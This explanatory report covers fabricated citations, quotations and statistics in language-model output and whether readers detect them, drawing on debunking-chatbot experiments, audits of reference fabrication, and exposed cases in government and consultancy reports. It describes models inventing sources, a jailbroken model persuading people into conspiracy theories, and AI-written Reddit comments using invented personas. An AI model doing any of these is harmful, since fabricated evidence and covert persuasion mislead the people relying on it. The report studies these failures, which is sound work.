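# Fabricated citations and statistics in arguments written by language models, and whether readers notice them

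## How chatbots argue with evidence, and why invented evidence matters

Fabricated evidence is a nonexistent study, quotation, source or figure that a language model presents as real. It matters especially when a chatbot tries to change someone's mind, because chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts such as names, dates, measurements and findings. Someone in the middle of an argument can rarely stop to check them.

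A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from its training text which words tend to follow which. It answers a question by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment to the text so far, without looking up a source. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who audited five popular chatbots on health questions in February 2025, similarly say that the systems by default infer patterns from their training data and do not access live information (quoted in HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics*, 2026). Citations follow a regular format (surnames, year, title, journal), so a model can write a plausible false one as easily as a true one. It tends to cite a study correctly if the study appears often in the training text. For an obscure study, it can give the right journal with the wrong authors, or cite a paper that doesn't exist. None of the five chatbots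 gave Tiller and colleagues a fully accurate reference list.

Many chatbots can now use a search engine and take details from the pages they retrieve, though they may still misreport what those pages say. The chatbot in the best-known experiment on correcting conspiracy beliefs had no browsing tool, so the facts it offered came from what it had learned in training.

### The debunking dialogue

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand disagreed with much of the psychology of conspiracy belief. Psychologists usually argue that people hold such beliefs because they satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being special, and that counterevidence therefore doesn't change their minds. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Committed believers know a great deal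 about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory because of quite different evidence, which a standard rebuttal won't address.

A debunking dialogue, in which a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes or is unsure about, gets round this by starting with the participant's own case. The participant describes a theory they find credible, then the specific evidence or events that led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, at the time OpenAI's newest model, summarizes the theory in one sentence, which the participant rates from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The survey software passes the theory, the rating and the reasons to the model, and the reasons serve as the opening message of the chat. The conversation lasts three rounds and takes 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often run to hundreds of words.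 The participant then rates the same sentence again. About 40 percent of participants were in a control group and talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" people out of the belief. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reproduces the instructions used on the public version of the chatbot, debunkbot.com. These call for a reply in simple language, based on the user's reasoning. They include no request for sources and no truth constraint, which is an instruction to use only accurate claims.

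The paper reports two studies with a total of 2,190 believers. In Study 1, belief in the chosen theory fell by 21.4 percent after the dialogue and by 1.0 percent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In Study 2, the falls were 19.4 and 2.9 percent, and the difference was 12.3 points. The falls after the dialogue are usually summarized as "about 20 percent". The researchers went back to the Study 1 participants after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Belief in theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 3 points.

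Despite the 20 percent fall in belief, nearly three quarters of those who had the dialogue in Study 1 ended at or above the midpoint of the scale. The other 27.4 percent ended below it, compared with 2.4 percent of controls. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

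The main effect looks safe enough to build on, but the exact figures also need some care. In 2026 *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a code-merging error had put extraneous rows into the public dataset. They told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data in the Dryad repository. The primary analyses there cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the description still reports a fall of roughly 20 percent that persisted for two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist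 at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

Results from the public website are much weaker evidence, but they show how responses varied, which the averages hide. Among visitors who finished a conversation and shared their data, Dollman found that 61 percent came out less certain of their theory, 23 percent unchanged and 17 percent more certain. There was no control group, and the visitors were mostly well-educated Democrats who had chosen to try the chatbot. Some of the 17 percent may have become more certain because they caught the chatbot inventing evidence. Trolling or careless use of the rating slider could produce the same number, and Dollman's figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

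### Why evidence is the working part

Rand gave a typical example of a rebuttal in an interview carried by To Vima. People who think the September 11 attacks were an inside job often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel beams. The reply is that a building can fall without its steel melting. At 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, steel loses about half its strength, and by Rand's account the fires burned at such temperatures for over an hour in the South Tower and nearly two hours in the North Tower. The reply depends on a temperature, a fraction and two durations, and a reader who did not already know them would have found 900 degrees and two thirds just as convincing. Rand's figure for the South Tower is slightly too high, since the tower fell 56 minutes after the plane struck it.

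The chatbot's manner may also have helped change people's minds, since it was patient and polite, took their reasons seriously, and wrote a lot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these possibilities in a follow-up experiment, *Just the facts* (2025), in which 1,297 people talked to GPT-4 under eight variations of the dialogue. In some versions, participants learned in advance that the AI aimed to change their minds, or had to debate it. In others, the model kept its answers short, or offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The debunking effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

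The eight arms averaged at most about 160 people each, so a null result in one of them does not rule out a small effect. The other findings support the same conclusion, however. When the researchers classified the model's tactics, only reasoning-based ones significantly mediated belief change, meaning that they statistically accounted for part of it. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the rational, evidence-focused approach.

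Other teams found similar results. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes election experiments in which chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when researchers barred them from using facts and evidence. According to The Decoder, a fact-heavy strategy was the most persuasive of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an experiment with 1,224 people. The dialogue did better than a comparison message that labelled the belief a conspiracy theory but gave no counterarguments.

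Breaking news is a partial exception, because there is little evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Some of them thought the shooting was staged, and some thought it was an inside job. The dialogue reduced these beliefs by a modest 0.38 standard deviations and beat a static fact sheet. Here the model worked partly by urging caution and critical thinking. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, which covers this experiment and a later one on the killing of Charlie Kirk, adds that the chatbot said so when there was too little information to draw a conclusion. That is presumably the honest response when a model has run out of facts, but a model pressed to persuade could invent some instead.

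None of this shows that the evidence has to be true. *Just the facts* removed counterevidence and the effect disappeared, but a reader who believes an invented study is real will also see it as counterevidence.

### The argument, and its rival

It is natural to fear that fabrication will wreck this kind of correction. A believer who already distrusts official sources catches the chatbot citing a paper that does not exist, concludes that the whole conversation was propaganda, and goes back to the theory. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

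1. Persuasive conversations contain fabrications.
2. Readers notice some of them.
3. Noticing one lowers trust in the source's other claims, including the true ones.
4. The lowered trust is enough to undo the correction.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, and it weakens quickly if several are only partly true. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one conversation in ten contains a fabrication and one reader in five notices it. If the two readers in a hundred who catch one lose the entire benefit, an average fall in belief of 20 percent becomes 19.6 percent. If half of all conversations contain a fabrication and half of readers notice, the average fall is only 15 percent. It could be smaller still if people who catch a fabrication end up more convinced of the theory than before. This calculation also assumes that readers don't influence each other. One believer who posts the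 invented citation online could put off many people who never noticed anything themselves or never used the chatbot.

In the *Science* paper, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a set of example conversations as true. This is reassuring about whether chatbots fabricate evidence, but the conversations came from one model with one set of instructions.

In this report, noticing or detecting fabrications means doubting false claims more often than true ones. Suspicion is a general tendency to doubt the source, whether or not its claims are true. Someone who doubts everything a chatbot writes will doubt the fabrications too, but hasn't detected them. A suspicious reader may resist the correction from the first line, and would resist a perfectly accurate chatbot just as much.

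A chatbot that loses a person's trust may still be able to correct a false belief. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people with more trust in generative AI, but even for participants with minimal trust, the estimated fall in belief had a median of 9.8 points, compared with averages of 12.3 and 16.8 points in the two studies. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on an experiment with 955 people in which the effect did not depend on whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person. If people mostly judge the claims and pay little attention to the speaker, discovering one false claim might do little to weaken the chatbot's other claims. However, neither experiment tested what happens when a person discovers a specific lie partway through a conversation, which may affect them differently from distrust they already had.

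The competing worry is that readers don't notice false claims and find them just as persuasive as true ones. Fabrications would then not weaken the correction, and might even strengthen it. Costello and colleagues wrote that "hallucinations or lies may afford more compelling arguments", so a model with fewer restrictions might be more persuasive than a careful one. The harm would be that people give up a false theory for reasons that are also false, and that anyone could use the same method to spread the theory.

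The best evidence for this worry comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The model argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others (a "bunking dialogue"). A jailbroken version, without the usual safeguards, raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. These participants had no settled view to defend, so the result does not directly apply to committed believers, who may know enough about their subject to spot a wrong date or a nonexistent paper.

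The 2024 study offers weak evidence in the other direction. In 1.2 percent of cases, about two dozen people, the participant named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instruction to argue them out of it, but these participants' belief did not fall significantly. With so few people, the estimate is very imprecise (its confidence interval runs from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52), and the result may only mean that the model conceded the point instead of inventing a case against it.

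The two worries rest on opposite assumptions about whether a reader notices invented evidence. A reader who notices it may reject a correction that contains it, but is also harder to talk into a conspiracy theory with it. Invented evidence can persuade a reader who doesn't notice it, whether the conclusion is true or false. Both worries could still be right about different people, if a few careful or hostile readers notice the inventions and everyone else accepts them.

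## What counts as a fabricated citation, quotation or statistic

Evidence is fabricated if the cited work doesn't exist or if the quotation or number is invented. A real work cited with wrong details, a real work that doesn't support the claim, and a true statement that misleads are not fabrications, though they can look the same to a reader. These problems take different checks to expose. For example, searching for a paper's title will show that the paper doesn't exist, but not that a real paper says something else.

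### Six kinds of bad evidence

A nonexistent work is an article, book or report that nobody wrote. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One cites an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars in virtual environments. The reference includes a real journal, a volume and a page range, but the journal published no such article.

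Citing a real work with wrong details is different because a reader can still find the work. Another reference in Ansari's collection is to a paper on multistep reasoning. It leaves out two of the authors, adds a researcher who wasn't one of them, and gives the wrong conference and year, but the title still leads to the right paper.

Researchers disagree about where an error becomes a fabrication, which is partly why their reported rates differ. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details, so its count includes many flawed references to real works as well as invented ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is stricter, requiring both provably false bibliographic information and repeated manual searches that fail to find a valid record. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong detail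 as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. The simplest test is whether a work with that title exists.

An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not contain what the chatbot attributes to it. Chatbots that answer from retrieved documents are prone to this. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered from a document, its decision to attach a citation relied heavily on matching names in the document to names in the question. A citation produced that way shows little more than that the source is on the right subject, though larger models may work differently.

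An invented quotation attributes words to a person or document that never used them. The book cited may be real and the page number plausible, so confirming that the book exists doesn't show that the quotation is in it. An invented number is one that no source reports. A checker can look in the source if the chatbot names one. Without a source, checking a claim that steel loses two thirds of its strength at a certain temperature means finding data on structural steel and working out which kind of steel the chatbot meant.

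Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. A chatbot arguing that the September 11 attacks were an inside job could truthfully point out that no plane hit Building 7 of the World Trade Center, and that the building was in free fall for about two seconds. These facts look less suspicious once the reader knows that debris from the North Tower hit the building and that fires burned in it for about seven hours. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines paltering as literally true statements intended to mislead, but a language model's intentions are hard to establish, and the effect on the reader is the same whether or not the model intends to mislead. Restricting a system to true statements wouldn't prevent paltering because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, the system could still choose the true statements that favour its side.

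People can read any of these in five or ten seconds, but checking one takes much longer. The times in this table are rough estimates for one person with a search engine and library access.

| Problem | What the checker must do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent work | Search several indexes for the title, then look through the journal issue | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Real work with wrong details | Find the record and compare every field | 1 to 3 minutes |
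| Unsupported citation | Read the relevant part of the work, and sometimes all of it | 10 minutes to several hours |
| Invented quotation | Search the full text, or find a recording | 2 minutes if the text is online, hours if not |
| Invented number | Find the named source, or the best data if the chatbot names none | 5 minutes to an hour or more |
| Paltering | Find out what the statement leaves out | No natural end |

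Software can do the bibliographic checks much faster. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, looked up references in three databases at a median of 1.2 seconds each. But failing to find a paper doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. When Naser had a language model with web search re-examine 75 references that the databases hadn't matched, 8 turned out to be real. A database lookup also can't show whether a paper supports a claim. Someone has to read the paper to find out, and since the average debunking dialogue lasted 8.4 minutes, checking one citation properly could take longer than the conversation.

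### How a model invents a reference

Models usually invent references because someone asks for them. Naser gave ten models the same topics with and without a request for references, and found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers where none were requested. But the software that looked for citations required at least two features, such as an author and year, a journal name or an identifier, so it would have missed a passing mention of "a Purdue study". Debunking chatbots that aren't told to give sources are more likely to produce a vague mention like that than a full reference.

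Asking for citations has a much larger effect on fabrication in a finished chatbot than in a "base" model, which has only learned to predict text. Naboulsi used 900 questions to compare base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across twelve models, the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained versions. Post-training also raised overall fabrication from 4.8 to 56.7 percent.

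One possible reason is that training rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in a hard exam, who lose no marks for a wrong guess and get none for a blank answer. A grader who doesn't look up references would also reward one that looks right. Naboulsi's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a model that was only following the instruction to cite something would behave the same way.

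A familiar name can also lead a model to guess. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. According to a personal review of the paper, the model declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar names, and internal features that respond to familiar names turn off this refusal. A well-known researcher's name may therefore be enough to get an answer even if the model doesn't know what that researcher wrote.

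Once the model starts on a reference, it fills in the fields one after another:

1. *Authors.* The model writes surnames that often appear near the subject. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that recombine real-sounding surnames from the right field into teams that never wrote a paper together.
2. *Year.* Any recent year will look credible. In Naser's audit, the references that failed verification were on average about a year newer than the verified ones.
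3. *Title.* The names and the subject make certain technical terms likely, and the model arranges them in the usual form of a title. Some of these titles are close paraphrases of real ones.
4. *Journal.* The model adds a real journal or conference that publishes work of this kind.
5. *Identifier.* The model writes digits in the right format. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, numbers its records more or less consecutively, so a made-up number in the right range will usually open a genuine page.

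A wrong identifier can fool readers who check the reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave the correct title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another model gave an immunotherapy paper the identifier of an economics paper. A reader who clicks the link and sees a real article will think the reference is sound unless they compare the titles.

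Nothing in this process forces the fields to belong to the same paper. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 computer science references from nine open models. When they asked for 15 references at a time, no model gave the right authors in more than 13.3 percent of cases, while the best model got 40.2 percent of titles right. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from one model's internal activity whether a given field was wrong. Each probe scored 0.81 to 0.92 on its own field, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields. The internal activity that indicates a wrong author is therefore nearly useless for detecting a wrong title, and a reference can easily have some fields right and others wrong.

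### Why obscure subjects are worse

Models tend to cite well-known studies correctly. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word if they had more than about 1,000 citations. If a paper appeared only once or twice in the training data, the model can easily produce names and titles typical of the field instead of the paper's actual details.

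Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put numbers on this. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed the curve

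quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model, apparently counted in billions), S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural dropout prevention.

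Larger models do better but still have the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Small models can run out of real references to cite. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and used "Smith" in all 24 topics.

The formula explains about 60 percent of the variation in scores, and the number of published works is only a stand-in for what was in the models' training data. One of the researchers also co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four did the human validation and found that the service never passed a fabricated reference as real. Other studies have similar findings. Naser cites a test of GPT-4o on mental health in which 6 percent of references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29 percent on less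 familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, reports that models treat rare concepts much like nonexistent ones.

This suits debunking dialogues poorly, because they begin with the participant's own evidence. A committed believer may bring up a minor witness or a single frame of film that few people have written about. The more closely the chatbot tailors its reply to such a detail, the less writing it has to draw on.

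### How often models invent references on request

The figures people still quote most often date from 2023, when Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated.

Topaz and colleagues published the broadest recent test in September 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and had no web search. The researchers then searched four indexes for every title in the 24,518 responses.

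The indexes contained no matching paper for 55.4 percent of the responses. Another 30.9 percent named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0 percent named a real paper without one, and in 1.7 percent the model declined to answer. Only 14.9 percent of the responses were correct in every field the researchers checked. Among references to real papers with working identifiers, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was correct only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically gave the right first author and made up the others.

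Fabrication rates varied widely around the average. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4 percent of its references. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 10.2 percent, but that includes the 52.1 percent of requests it declined. Of the references it did give, 21.3 percent were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3 percent, so newer models do better but are still not safe to rely on.

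These requests were difficult because, in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself a fabrication from the published paper, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap. Models have an easier task when they can pick any well-known work on a broad topic.

In Naser's audit of March 2026, ten models produced 69,557 citations on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing. Naser reports hallucination rates from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but these rates depend heavily on the scoring. Each reference could earn up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and needed 80 to pass. With a pass mark of 65, the rates range from 9.3 to 23.8 percent, and the overall rate falls from about 42 to 17 percent. A web-search check confirmed that 71 of 75 references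 scoring between 65 and 79 were genuine, which supports the lower mark.

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. Only 6 percent of the failures, or about 2.5 percent of all citations, bore no detectable resemblance to any real paper. This probably undercounts invented references, because a made-up title that uses a field's usual terms will resemble some real title by accident. Ansari concludes the opposite, having found that 66 of his 100 references were entirely invented. But his sample came from a tool that flags references it can't verify, so it would have left out many real papers cited with small errors.

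A language model with web search can still get the details of a citation wrong. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 web search and 104 vague descriptions of papers to identify. It returned a perfect reference for 28.2 percent of them, and in 6.7 percent it put false information into a field. In one case it changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. When software copied each record straight from a bibliographic database, the share of perfect references rose to 82.7 percent and the false details disappeared.

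None of these rates is the rate of false claims in a persuasive conversation, where chatbots state many facts and give few formal references.

### Hard cases

If newspapers and official reports have repeated a false statistic for years, a model that repeats it makes a false claim but hasn't fabricated evidence, because the figure was already in its sources. *TruthfulQA* (2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for the general problem of models learning false claims because people keep writing them. *AI Deception* (2023) gives the example of the false claim that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. Readers who check a false figure may well find it on a respectable page and trust the chatbot more as a result. An accuracy audit may also pass the claim unless the auditor traces the figure to its origin.

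A citation of a nonexistent study is fabricated even if other papers cite the same study and the model copied it from one of them. Ansari traced one invented reference to an early version of another paper, so the model may have copied it. Such copying seems to be rare. When Topaz and colleagues tested models on passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, the models that fabricated references generally produced different ones.

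A chatbot can also attribute a correct figure to a study that doesn't exist. Suppose it writes that steel loses half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit "according to a 2004 study", and there was no such study. The figure and the attribution are separate claims, and only the attribution is false. An auditor who checks only the figure will mark the sentence as accurate, so a low share of false claims doesn't rule out invented sources. A sceptical reader who searches for the study and finds nothing might reject the correct figure too.

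If a model invents a study and presents it as real, the study counts as fabricated evidence whether the model was following instructions to invent it or made a mistake while trying to answer honestly. A made-up study in a short story doesn't count, because nobody presents it as real. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* discusses a standard that also doesn't require intent, under which an AI system must not "negligently" produce statements that are unacceptably likely to be false.

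The difference still matters for assigning blame and for predicting how often models will fabricate. Topaz and colleagues and Naser measured models that were trying to meet an honest request, so their rates can't be used to predict how much a model will invent when a user who wants to deceive tells it to. Many cases fall between these two. Naboulsi doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive, but just asking them for sources made them fabricate far more often.

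## Documented cases and how they were found

Most people who publish a language model's fabrications seem not to know it. They ask the model for supporting evidence and don't look up what it gives them. Six cases of published arguments supported by fabricated evidence became public in 2025 and 2026, and only one involved deliberate deception.

| Document or experiment | Who exposed it | Time until exposure | What the authors withdrew |
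|---|---|---|---|
| University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, from November 2024 | The researchers themselves | The whole experiment, about 4 months | Their plan to publish |
| US "MAHA" report on children's health, May 2025 | Reporters at NOTUS | 1 week | References only |
| Deloitte report for the Australian government, July 2025 | A law academic | Under 2 months | References and a quotation |
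| EY Canada report on loyalty-scheme fraud, 2025 | GPTZero | Several months | The whole report |
| KPMG report on AI agents, October 2025 | GPTZero | 7½ months | The whole report |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | Reporters at News24 | 2 weeks | The whole draft |

### Government documents

South Africa's government published its draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, after the Cabinet approved it. Two weeks later, the news site News24 revealed that some of the academic sources were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports that at least six of the 67 academic references were fabricated. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reprints part of a letter that lists six of them. One is an article by Babatunde and Mnguni in the "AI Policy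 Journal", with volume, issue and page numbers. Others name real journals, such as *AI & Society*.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the entire draft on 26 April. He said the failure had compromised the policy's integrity and credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He didn't say any of its proposals, which included a national AI commission and tax breaks, were wrong. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has since promised a new draft by March.

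In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission, chaired by the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children with more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author on one of them, said she had not written it. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", and the administration replaced the references but kept the report's conclusions.

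A document can also contain a few bad references among hundreds of good ones. *Five Times AI Hallucinations Embarrassed Governments* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which German university researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492.

### Consultants' reports

Deloitte's report for the Australian government reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it cited. Deloitte corrected the report but left its recommendations unchanged. It also refunded money to the government, according to *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers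 flag hallucinations, fake citations* in The Indian Express.

EY Canada recalled its whole report in May 2026. According to AB magazine, an accountancy publication, an investigation had judged up to 60 percent of the references to be hallucinated. The report's figures also contradicted each other, which a careful reader could have noticed without looking anything up. Its summary put the global loyalty points market at over $200 billion, with 30 to 50 percent of that unused, but later pages gave over $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone.

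The best-documented case is KPMG's *Total Experience*, a report on how companies around the world use AI agents. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, examined all 45 of the report's references for *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It found that five accurately identified a real source, 28 garbled the details of one, and 12 were too vague to trace.

Many of the claims the references were supposed to support were also false or exaggerated. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify, it judged that 12 supported what KPMG had written, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim. KPMG credited the Japanese railway company JR East with AI agents that predict disruptions, and cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. It also described a chatbot at the airline Emirates that could change bookings, but the airline's "Sara"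 is a robot assistant that can't change them.

The organisations described in the report were well placed to spot such errors. The Next Web reports that UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and Britain's National Health Service told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's account of their AI was wrong. KPMG then took down the report, but trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated claims from it, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it.

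GPTZero makes a less convincing case against one of the report's statistics, that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. It doubts the number because another KPMG publication from the same month gives 71 percent. But KPMG attributed the 55 percent only to its own "research", which could have been a different survey.

### An invented witness

The Zurich experiment is the only one of the six cases in which the people responsible set out to mislead readers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They didn't tell anyone that a machine was writing. Some comments used invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who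 opposed Black Lives Matter.

An invented witness is a nonexistent source, but readers can't check one because no database lists people's life stories. The researchers wrote in a draft of their results that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. This is only weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum forbids users from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

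### What the cases leave open

In the five written reports, the people who caught the fabrications mostly looked something up or already knew the facts. Rudge knew his colleague's work, and Keyes knew her own. There is little sign that ordinary readers caught fabrications from the writing alone, though some may have noticed and not told anyone.

These cases can't show how common fabrication is, because they include only what someone discovered. The delays in the table have the same bias, since a report that nobody checks never gets a date of exposure. The cases also depend on where people look. GPTZero uses an automated search to find suspicious reports and advertises its product in the articles about them, so the prominence of consultants may partly reflect its choice of targets. Nobody has published a count of the consultants' reports that had no such problems.

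It is often unclear whether a language model wrote the false references. CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* quotes Malatsi calling this "the most plausible explanation", while TechnoMag reported that an internal inquiry had confirmed it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement in the KPMG report as unconfirmed. The Deloitte case is clearer because the firm's corrected report disclosed the use of GPT-4o.

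Comparing documents from before and after chatbots became common gives indirect evidence. For *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) searched the papers from four high-performance computing conferences for references whose titles could not be found at the cited location or elsewhere. They found none in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, where 13 of 353 papers had at least one. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no authors disclosed using it for references. One paper included a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds, though its authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar. Bienz and colleagues say they can't prove that a model wrote any particular false reference.

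### How many fabricated references reach research papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models, published a much larger audit with colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Their software scanned about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. It counted a reference as fabricated if none of four large databases contained its title, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

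That is a tiny share of the papers, but it has risen fast. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise began in earnest in mid-2024, which fits the spread of AI writing tools, given the usual delay before publication. The team doesn't rule out other causes, such as changes in indexing or more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers). The Decoder reports that two authors appeared on eleven papers from one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references in total.

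In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone.

The wider coverage explains only part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in PubMed Central were adding 8,140 hallucinated references a month by August 2025, twice the total that Topaz's team found in more than three years.

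The main reason is probably that Topaz's team left out the references most likely to be fabricated. Of the 125.6 million references in the papers they studied, they checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). Publishing software often adds this identifier after matching a reference to a real PubMed record. A nonexistent paper usually has no record to match, so many fabrications may have been among the 28.5 million references the team excluded. Zhao and colleagues searched for titles whether or not the reference had an identifier.

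The two teams also counted differently. Topaz's team classified individual references, so their total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues first measured how often titles went unmatched before chatbots arrived, for reasons such as parsing errors and obscure sources. They then attributed the later increase to language models, without deciding which references were false. Their estimate is too high if researchers have also begun to cite more material that the databases don't cover. It could also be too low, because the team accepted any title that several papers had already cited, even if they couldn't find the work. The full-year figure is partly a projection, since the data end in August.

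The gap remains large when both results are expressed per reference. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27 percent for PubMed Central, or one in 370.

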